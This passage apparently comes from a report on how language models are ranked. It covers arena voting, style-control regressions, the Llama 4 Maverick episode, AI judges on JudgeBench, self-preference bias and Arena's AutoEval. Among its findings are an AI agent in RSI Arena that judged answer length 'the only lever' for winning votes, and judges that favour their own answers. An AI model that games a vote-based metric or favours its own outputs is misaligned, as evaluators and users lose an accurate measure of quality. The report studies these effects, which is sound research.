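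The weights depend on which features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

### Rank changes in 2024 and the addition of tone

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

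| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

These changes match what many users thought of the models at the time. This supports the method only weakly, because LMSYS had gone looking for an explanation in response to those same opinions.

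In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But the regression weights for tone were small (0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative) compared with 0.238 for length, and the weight for emoji was practically zero. Much of the advantage of very positive answers probably came from their length or from the models that wrote them, since newer models tended to be better and more expressive.

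Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some visitors ask the models to "roast" them and vote for the one that does.

Even the small weights for tone may partly reflect correctness. LMArena's example of a negative tone is an answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, given that she has three brothers, each with two sisters. The answer includes a complaint about the wording and puts the number at seven, when the correct number is one. A voter who didn't mind the tone could easily reject that answer because it is wrong.

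### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta gave LMArena a good reason to add tone a few days before it did so. In early April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That score put the model in second place, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version.

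LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

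The episode, often cited as proof that style can earn a high rank, shows that a developer can gain a great deal by tuning a model for votes, but style control can account for only a small part of that gain. With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting explained the whole difference between the two versions, it should have fallen much closer to the released version, although the released version's place might also have changed under the same adjustment.

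Tone probably explains some of the rest. Arena reports that the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking when it controlled for tone and emoji as well, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Emoji can't have contributed much if their near-zero weight is right. The experimental version may also have followed instructions better or made fewer mistakes, and nobody has published a test ruling this out.

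Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time, on an index built from benchmarks. This rank and the arena rank come from different lists, so they don't show that voters underrated the model.

### Length and formatting on other arenas

Three arenas run by other organisations have since found the same preference for longer answers, with different voters and different models.

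Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside the company's chat application, which occasionally asks users to compare their current model with another. Nearly nine in ten of these users have a college degree. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

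*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, train the same unfinished language model for six days in autumn 2026. Visitors to a research conference and to the project's website then compared answers from the resulting models. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

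Percentages like these mix two effects, since some models that write long answers are better for unrelated reasons, and some answers may win because they are long. The largest of the new studies does more to separate these effects. Compar:IA is an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters need no account and are unpaid, and that schools and universities use the arena widely.

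Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive French votes on 116 models. They measured each answer as it stood when the visitor voted and compared regression results with and without a separate term for each model. Including these terms prevents a feature from appearing to win votes merely because popular models tend to have it. The figures are changes in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

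| Feature | Without a term for each model | With a term for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Popular models write longer sentences, but once the regression controls for which model wrote an answer, longer sentences hardly predict a win. Bold text and varied vocabulary still predict one. Vocabulary variety is measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, so repetitive answers score low.

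A 16.8% increase in the odds turns an even match into 54 to 46, and an 11% increase turns it into about 53 to 47. In the same regression, length raised the odds by 8.3% and headers by 6.8%, while the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures aren't comparable with Arena's weights, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between the two answers without dividing it by the answers' total.

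Specific names and technical terms make an answer's vocabulary more varied, and voters may want that detail. But the association between varied vocabulary and votes was still 13.3% after the researchers removed capitalised words, a rough way of excluding names, and 11.7% after they removed common function words such as articles.

Bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when visitors voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% when they voted after more than one. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Voters in longer conversations may rely less on visual cues because they have seen how each model handles a correction or keeps to a request. People who continue a conversation may also be more careful readers. Only 11% of votes came after more than one question, so the larger effect of bold text applies to most votes.

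### Whether adjusted rankings follow capability more closely

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with three rankings made from the same votes: one unadjusted, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for formatting, length and language together. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and several benchmarks, where 1 means the models are in the same order.

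| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Formatting removed | Formatting, length and language removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
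| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Removing formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks tested, including two that are not in the table. Each difference could be due to chance. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real drop, but much weaker evidence than seven independent tests would give, because the benchmarks share many of the same models. The results suggest that the adjustment did not bring the ranking noticeably closer to capability and may have moved it slightly further away.

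Style control can still move individual models a long way. On the public Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Neither model had a matching score on Epoch's index, so the benchmark comparison can't show whether those moves were improvements, though many people would find the adjusted order more believable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did have scores, and Pro's was about 15 points higher. Yet Pro ranked below the older, smaller Flash both before the adjustment, when Pro was 15th and Flash fifth, and after it, when Pro was 27th and Flash 12th.

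Huang, Wang and colleagues' comparison was cleaner in one respect, because all ten models started from the same base. They measured how far each had closed the gap to NVIDIA's own finished version on 12 benchmarks. Style control cut the spread of the ten models' scores from 365 points to 208, which lowers the best model's expected share of wins over the worst from 89% to 77%. The correlation between the scores and benchmark progress was 0.73 before the adjustment and 0.72 after.

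A rank correlation depends only on the models' order, so it stays the same if the adjustment narrows the gaps between models without reordering them. The adjustment mostly did that here. The lowest-rated model gained 91 points and was still last. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether 365 or 208 points is more accurate.

A model's typical answer length also still correlated with its score after the adjustment, at 0.72 compared with 0.78 before. Either the agents that trained better models also taught them to write fuller answers, or the four style terms missed part of length's effect on votes.

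The second stage of the experiment points to the same problem. Each agent received the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek's agent grew from 61 tokens, or a few short sentences, to 508. Measured against NVIDIA's version, its adjusted score rose by 172 points, while its benchmark progress rose by 4 percentage points. A 61-token answer often leaves out information the visitor needed, so a large part of the score gain may be deserved. But an agent optimizing only for votes would also have made the answers longer. One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" it had.

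A model could also gain points without writing longer answers. The model trained by StepFun's agent rose by 98 points with answers about as long as before, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra did not lose points even though its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

### Whether style counts for more than it used to

If voters struggle to judge better models, they might rely more on length and formatting, and the regression weights on those features should grow. The available figures don't show this growth, but it could easily be there without showing up in them.

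| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first stage | RSI Arena, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

On Arena, the regression weight for response length hardly changed in eight months. The 2025 regression also included tone and emoji, which could have absorbed some of the effect of length, but the change is small either way. No published study appears to have tracked the weights on Arena since then, so the evidence leaves out every current frontier model.

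The RSI Arena figures can't show whether these effects have changed over time. The two stages took place within about two weeks of each other, and the estimates for length range from 0.169 to 0.394, with margins of error so wide that both ends of the range are compatible with Arena's 0.249. Lists seem to have influenced votes more on RSI Arena than on Arena in 2024. But the RSI Arena votes came from different people judging ten small, closely related models, so this difference isn't evidence of a trend.

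For hard prompts, LMSYS published rank changes but no separate weights. Across the 19 models in both of its lists, style control moved a model by an average of 2.7 places on all prompts and 2.3 on hard ones. That gives no sign that style mattered more on hard prompts, but rank is a crude measure because a difference of a few points can move a model several places where the ranking is crowded. Scale AI sorted its prompts by difficulty but did not report the effect of length at each level.

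In Compar:IA's results, bold text raised the odds of winning by 64% in politics, 44% in law and 36% in health, compared with 15% in education. Most people find answers about law and health hard to check, which would fit the idea that voters rely on appearance when they can't judge the content. Politics fits this explanation less well, and the estimates for the smaller subjects are imprecise. Bold text may also make legal and medical answers easier to use by highlighting the important parts.

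No study has measured whether the weights are larger between models of nearly equal quality. Zilinskas and colleagues came closest by splitting the models into three tiers by rating. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% in battles within the bottom tier and by 13.5% within the top tier, so it did not matter more among the strongest models. However, the tiers depend on the same votes, and two models in one tier can still be far apart in rating.

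Style can decide more votes when models are closer in quality, even if voters give it the same weight. Using Arena's 2024 weight for length, an answer one standard deviation longer raises a model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, but raises a 90% chance only to 92%. That length advantage is worth about 43 rating points, more than the 26 points separating the top ten models on Arena in November 2026.

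### Bias or a sign of a better answer

Style control corrects a bias if voters prefer length itself, but if they prefer longer answers because those cover more, it removes the difference in quality that the arena was supposed to measure. Suppose people ask for advice about a lease, and a good answer covers several separate points, each taking about 80 words. Voters who count the points covered will cast the same votes as voters who pick the longer answer without reading. The regression gives length a large weight in both cases, and style control removes the voters' whole reason for choosing.

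Real votes lie somewhere between the two, and a regression on votes can't show where. LMSYS acknowledged this from the start, giving the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. On Compar:IA, how heavily a model formats its answers correlates with its unadjusted score at 0.60. If stronger models format more, adjusting for formatting will lower their scores even where the formatting didn't influence any voters.

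In Scale AI's tests, OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface Scale used, while its rivals' answers were formatted. Controlling for formatting raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. That correction seems fair, because a developer could quickly fix missing formatting. Scale also found that people preferred answers that took longer to load. Controlling for loading time dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful work. But extra thinking takes time and sometimes improves an answer, and in those cases the adjustment penalises the model for useful thinking.

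Some of the preference for length must be bias, at least among careless raters such as the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment. In other settings, length seems to matter less than arena votes suggest. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare pairs of texts designed to differ in quality. The better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers found no clear sign that people chose the longer text more often when the gap in length was bigger, as they should have if they were going by length.

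They also asked people to judge the pairs again after reversing which text was longer. The researchers say that even this can't isolate a length bias. Rewriting a text to make it longer or shorter may also add or cut useful analysis.

Style control also fails to remove the effect of any feature it doesn't measure. If a model wins extra votes by always sounding sure of itself, those votes still count as the model's own merit, because the regression has no term for confidence. The experiments on assertive wording suggest that this could be a large omission. Arena's four features also leave out vocabulary, which was among the most reliable predictors on Compar:IA. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language to the formatting terms, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places from its unadjusted rank and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34. Each choice of features produces a different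 "style-controlled" ranking, and the votes don't show which is right. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

Formatting, unlike length, is easy to test directly. An arena could take one model's answer, show half the voters the original and the other half a copy without bold text and headers, and compare how often each version wins. The words would be identical, so any difference would come from the formatting. It would take roughly 11,000 decisive votes in total to measure, to within two percentage points, an effect as small as the one for bold text on Compar:IA, which is about 2.6 points in an even match. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still asking for one in September 2026.

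## AI judges on questions they cannot answer themselves

An AI judge can read two long answers in seconds and compare them line by line, so it should avoid the errors that people make by hurrying. But to tell which answer is wrong, it often has to work out the right one itself, which is hard on the questions that separate the best models, because good models still get those wrong. On Arena's mathematics prompts, when only one of the two answers was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. Researchers have also tested AI judges this way.

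### Pairs with one right answer

*JudgeBench* has 350 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. The questions come from existing tests with answer keys: 154 from college-level exams, 98 reasoning problems such as logic puzzles, 56 from mathematics competitions and 42 from programming contests.

GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so they are similar in style and a judge gains little by relying on length or layout. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They also removed answers that failed to match the answer key only because of their format.

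Each judge judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It scored a point if it picked the right answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model scored a point, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard-Auto.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
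| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |

Longer reasoning helped most when the judge could work out the answer, because thinking for longer rarely supplies a fact the model doesn't know. With high rather than low reasoning effort, o3-mini gained 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on coding, but less than 5 on knowledge.

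These scores are out of date. The newest similar figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, whose three 2026 judges chose the better answer in 91–93% of pairs with a trusted label. Their result can't be compared directly with JudgeBench's, but today's judges have very likely improved a great deal. If a judge were right 92% of the time on Arena's mathematics battles, a model with a five-point lead in accuracy would win by a margin of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 among the voters.

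### Why the scores are hard to compare with the voters' 74%

JudgeBench's scoring rule gives judges lower scores than the voters' test would. JudgeBench describes GPT-4o's 51% with a simpler prompt as no better than guessing, but that is true only if a guessing judge keeps its first guess after the answers are swapped, which would score 50%. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time.

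A voter sees the two answers in only one order, while an AI judge sees them in both and fails if its verdicts contradict each other. To compare them fairly, we would have to count half of the judge's contradictory pairs as correct. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better prompt. Ignoring ties, its accuracy in a single reading would be 57% if none of its failures were contradictions and 78% if all of them were. The voters' 74% falls within that range, but below the range for o3-mini at high effort, which is 81% to 90%.

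The best judges of early 2025 therefore probably beat Arena's voters at recognising a right answer, and they did so on harder questions.

The same rule distorts the comparison with reward models. They score each answer separately, so their verdict is the same in either order and they avoid the penalty for contradictions. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, where guessing would score 50%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a judge. *JudgeBench* concludes that developers can train a weak model to check a stronger one. That may be possible, but some of the 21-point gap comes from the penalty. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%. Reward models are better than AI judges at predicting arena votes, but that is a different skill from identifying the correct answer.

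### Solving a problem and judging an answer

Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, as with the cubic equation from the 2023 study. To test this, JudgeBench also had four of the models solve the problems.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
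| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved the questions. This is partly a coincidence, because a guess is right 10% of the time on an exam question with ten options and more often when choosing between two answers. The differences between subjects are more informative. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at doing it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. A program can look correct and still fail on an unusual input, and these judges could only read the code, so a voter who runs it has an advantage.

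*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models that are better at answering questions are also better at judging answers. Eleven open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems, answered exam questions and wrote short programs. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. On pairs with exactly one right answer, the models that solved more problems also judged better, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for exam questions and 0.90 for programs.

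Part of that correlation comes from the design. Every pair contained the judge's own answer, so even a model that always voted for itself would have scored higher as a judge the more problems it solved. JudgeBench avoids this because GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and stronger models still tended to judge better. The link between solving and judging is probably real, but weaker than these correlations suggest.

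Chen and colleagues examined cases where the judge had answered wrongly and its opponent correctly. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver, still picked its own answer in 86% of these cases, and on exam questions in 73%. But across all mathematics pairs where only one answer was right, its votes for itself were correct 97% of the time.

Both figures can be true because most of its opponents were weaker, so its own answer was usually the right one. Let p be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is right, s the chance that it then picks that answer, and h the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. Its accuracy is at most

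p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − h)

If h is 0.86 and s is, for example, 0.98, a judge whose own answer is right in 96% of the pairs has an accuracy of about 95%. When its opponents are as good as it is, p is 50% and the same judge's accuracy drops to 56%. A high score against weak models is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would rank its equals.

### Whether judges favour an answer because it is theirs

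Qwen2.5-72B may have picked its wrong answers because it had written them, or because it couldn't do the problem and would have accepted any plausible wrong answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by replacing a judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. They left the competing right answers in place. A judge that favours its own writing should pick the wrong answer less often after the swap.

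The researchers reran experiments from four earlier papers in this way, on 37,448 questions. Only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant, and the measured effect shrank by an average of 89.6%. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had given its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, which leaves about 20 points that could be self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B was slightly more likely to pick another model's wrong answer than its own. On the exam questions, however, seven of the 11 models still clearly favoured their own answers.

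Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore ordinary error on questions that the judge could not answer. A vote for another model's wrong answer harms a leaderboard just as much, and barring a model from judging its own answers won't prevent it.

The swap also doesn't rule out that judges prefer answers that repeat their own mistakes, because Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers by whether they were wrong, not by what they said. If the right answer is 15 and both the judge and the other model answered 12, the judge may pick the other model's 12 because it matches its own result. The baseline counts this as general uncertainty, but the judge would be repeating a specific mistake. A discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests how this could happen. To mark an answer, the judge in effect answers the question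 again and compares, so two copies of one model will tend to agree even when both are wrong, as would one person on two occasions. Researchers could test this by splitting the swapped answers into those that match the judge's own mistake and those that don't.

It is less clear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit once they subtracted their baseline. Both could be right if reasoning prevents all kinds of mistakes, including those unrelated to who wrote the answer.

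### Giving the judge the right answer

If a judge fails because it lacks the right answer, supplying one should help. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 judged mathematics far better when it could compare answers with its own solution, but this works only for problems the judge can solve without distraction.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had experts mark answers to business and finance questions as correct or incorrect. Without a reference answer, AI judges agreed well with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. Giving the judges correct references written by people largely solved this problem, and a small judge with a good reference could do better than a much stronger judge using a reference it had written itself.

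An arena can't use this remedy for most of its prompts, because visitors keep typing in new questions and nobody writes reference answers for them. A fixed list of prompts, such as the 500 in Arena-Hard-Auto, would make the remedy possible, though many of those prompts have more than one good answer.

### Self-preference when there is no answer key

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI judges' preference for their own answers to open-ended requests, such as how to clean a showerhead (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*). Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

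Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When it compared two other models' answers, it picked any given one both times in 43%. The researchers count the 31-point difference as its self-preference. By this measure, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no clear lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the other model's answers most strongly, at −23 points.

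Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, although their introduction says that stronger models often have more self-preference. Of the thirteen models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a much worse one, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured their rivals by as much, and three did neither. Two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, picked the much better answer only 55% and 51% of the time. I think the prompt, which demanded a single letter, is a more likely cause of these low scores than the models themselves.

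A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline can't fully remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although the researchers say it does. If LongCat prefers long answers and also writes them, it will often pick its own, but when it compares two other models, neither will have written the longer answer every time. Its 31 points could therefore reflect a preference for a style it happens to write in. If other judges also preferred LongCat's answers to "equally good" ones, taste would be the better explanation.

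Four of the biased models were prompted to pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), with the majority of these choices deciding the verdict. This reduced their bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Other studies also suggest that self-preference depends on the model and the task. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared nine AI judges' ratings with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. Some judges favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same family. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no such bias when four models revised texts to meet instructions that could be checked objectively,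 presumably because a clear standard leaves less room for taste.

In September 2026, Arena found that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than its human voters chose them. At that rate, a model whose answers people choose in 40% of battles would choose its own in 68%, turning a 70-point rating deficit into a 131-point lead.

This is a good reason not to let a model judge itself on a leaderboard. It is weaker evidence of bias, because it measures the judge against the voters' choices, which may be wrong. The judge may have cast some of its extra votes for right answers that people failed to recognise, some for wrong answers it could not identify as wrong, and some for a familiar style. Restricting the comparison to battles with a known answer, and adding Roytburg and colleagues' swap, would show how much each contributes.

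### People and AI judges on the same answers

The most direct comparisons have people and AI judges rate the same answers to difficult questions. For GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI built an automated grader that agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Both figures measure agreement about which piece of work was better. There was no answer key, so they can't show whether the grader and the experts missed the same errors.

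Agreement was worse on a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models sat the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model graded their work, and its grades differed substantially from those of the examiners, who included experienced judges. Three candidates are too few to say how often an AI grader would be wrong, but we would expect this result if a judge can't reliably mark an exam that similar models can't pass.

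Even a strong AI judge can disagree with people about simple material. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a small chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. Human raters and GPT-5.4, which had the passages the chatbot had drawn on, scored its answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores were close on whether the answers stuck to those passages (1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from the raters), but GPT-5.4 scored the answers higher on correctness (1.44, compared with 1.24 from the raters).

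Most of the disagreement between GPT-5.4 and the people doesn't show in the averages. The study also reports kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.40 for sticking to the passages but only 0.14 for correctness. The judge could check whether an answer stuck to the passages by reading them, but judging correctness may have required knowledge that the passages didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was clearly more lenient than the people, though the people weren't necessarily right each time.

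In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, the AI assistant was more accurate than unaided people overall, but people did better on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. This suggests that people and AI judges don't always fail on the same questions.

No study appears to compare voters with AI judges on arena battles whose correct answers were established independently. The mathematics votes can't currently support that comparison because AI models wrote the answer key, so AI judges would be scored against AI-written answers. If mathematicians marked those battles instead, researchers could have several AI judges vote on the same pairs of responses, in both orders, and compare their accuracy with the voters'.

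### How errors add up

Such a study would measure how often each rater is wrong. For a leaderboard, it also matters whether the errors favour particular models.

An AI judge can be more accurate than human voters and still produce a worse ranking if its mistakes favour one model. Consider a hypothetical 100 battles between models A and B in which exactly one answer is right, 50 times A's and 50 times B's. Voters are right 74% of the time and their mistakes favour both models equally, so each model gets about 50 votes, which is the correct result. An AI judge is right 90% of the time, but its ten mistakes all favour A, because A comes from the same developer as the judge and tends to make the same errors. The judge gives A 60 votes and B 40, which puts A about 70 rating points ahead even though the models are equally good.

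Human errors don't always cancel out either. If each voter had an independent 74% chance of being right on every problem, a majority of five voters would be right 89% of the time. But suppose voters are right 90% of the time on seven problems in ten and only 37% of the time on the other three, where a wrong answer looks better. The average is still 74%, but a majority of five would be right only 77% of the time, because most voters would choose the same wrong answers on those three. Arena usually collects a single vote on each pair of answers, so errors can cancel only across different prompts.

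*Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank*, a company's press release about a 2026 study, reports that 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged one another's answers. The scores models received from their peers had a correlation of 0.90 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. The company concludes that models can't reliably judge their own quality. However, each peer score averages the opinions of several judges, which reduces noise, while a self-score comes from only one. With just 12 models, the true correlation for self-scores could be anywhere from about zero to 0.85.

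The result also applies to whole models rather than single answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that leading judges from different companies often make the same errors on single answers, so a panel of three provides much less information than three independent opinions would.

### When agreement overstates accuracy

People and AI judges both respond to presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices when researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. In separate tests, changes in length reversed 36.6% of its choices. GPT-4o is an old judge, and it might have reversed some of these choices even if the answers had stayed the same. Length and lists are also associated with winning human votes.

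This shared taste can make a poor judge look good. Suppose the voters and the judge see 100 battles, each with one right answer. In 60 of them, both can check the answers and choose correctly. In the other 40, both pick the longer answer, which is right half the time. The judge agrees with the voters in all 100 battles, but both are right in only 80.

Replacing this judge with one that gets 35 of the 40 hard battles right, regardless of length, raises accuracy to 95% but lowers agreement with the voters to about 80 battles. Anyone who chose between the two judges by their agreement with the voters would therefore pick the worse one.

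### Replacing the judge

A leaderboard's operator can at least replace an AI judge faster than its crowd of voters changes. On JudgeBench, the best score rose from 64% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81% with o3-mini, which was released less than a year later. During 2024, Arena's voters showed no measurable change in how often they picked the stronger of two unchanged models.

A leaderboard also has to rank the newest models, and there may be no stronger model to judge them. JudgeBench includes a second set of 270 pairs built from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of its judges without extended reasoning. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on these pairs, slightly below its 56.6% on the original set. Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, so GPT-4o judged Claude's answers better than Claude did.

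## AutoEval: Arena's use of human votes to calibrate an automated rater

People can vote on a new model's answers even if the model is better than every available AI judge, but the votes take days to accumulate. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score on the day of its release. AutoEval uses a reward model that Arena trained to predict which answer its voters would choose, rather than a general-purpose language model prompted to pick the better answer.

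### From old votes to a first score

The reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. Arena trains it on millions of votes so that the winning answer in each vote tends to score higher than the losing one.

To rate a new model, Arena takes four steps:

1. It samples real battles from the site, each with a prompt and two answers.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts and puts the new answer in place of one of the two originals.
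3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a fractional vote.
4. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on all the other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

The formula in the third step has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model:

new model's share of the vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−(its score − the other answer's score)))

If the new model's answer scores 1.2 and its opponent's scores 0.8, the new model gets 0.6 of a vote and its opponent gets 0.4. A model that averages 57% of the vote against an opponent rated 1500 would be rated about 1549.

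The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted. Arena can also choose the prompts for the answers rated by the reward model, so it can test a model in one field without waiting for visitors to ask about it.

The average of the reward model's fractional votes stabilizes with fewer prompts than the average of human votes. In a close match, human votes, which are whole, have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the fractional votes vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.15, they need less than a tenth as many prompts for the same precision. But this precision applies only to the reward model's own average, and running more prompts won't reveal whether that average differs from the voters'.

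Arena describes several difficulties in training such a model. Voters' expectations change over time, so the model needs recent votes as well as old ones. The differences between good answers keep getting subtler. In a long conversation, a vote may depend on something that happened several turns earlier. Ties are also hard to model, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones both have a score difference of zero. Arena says it has to model ties explicitly but doesn't explain how.

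### The test on models released after April 2026

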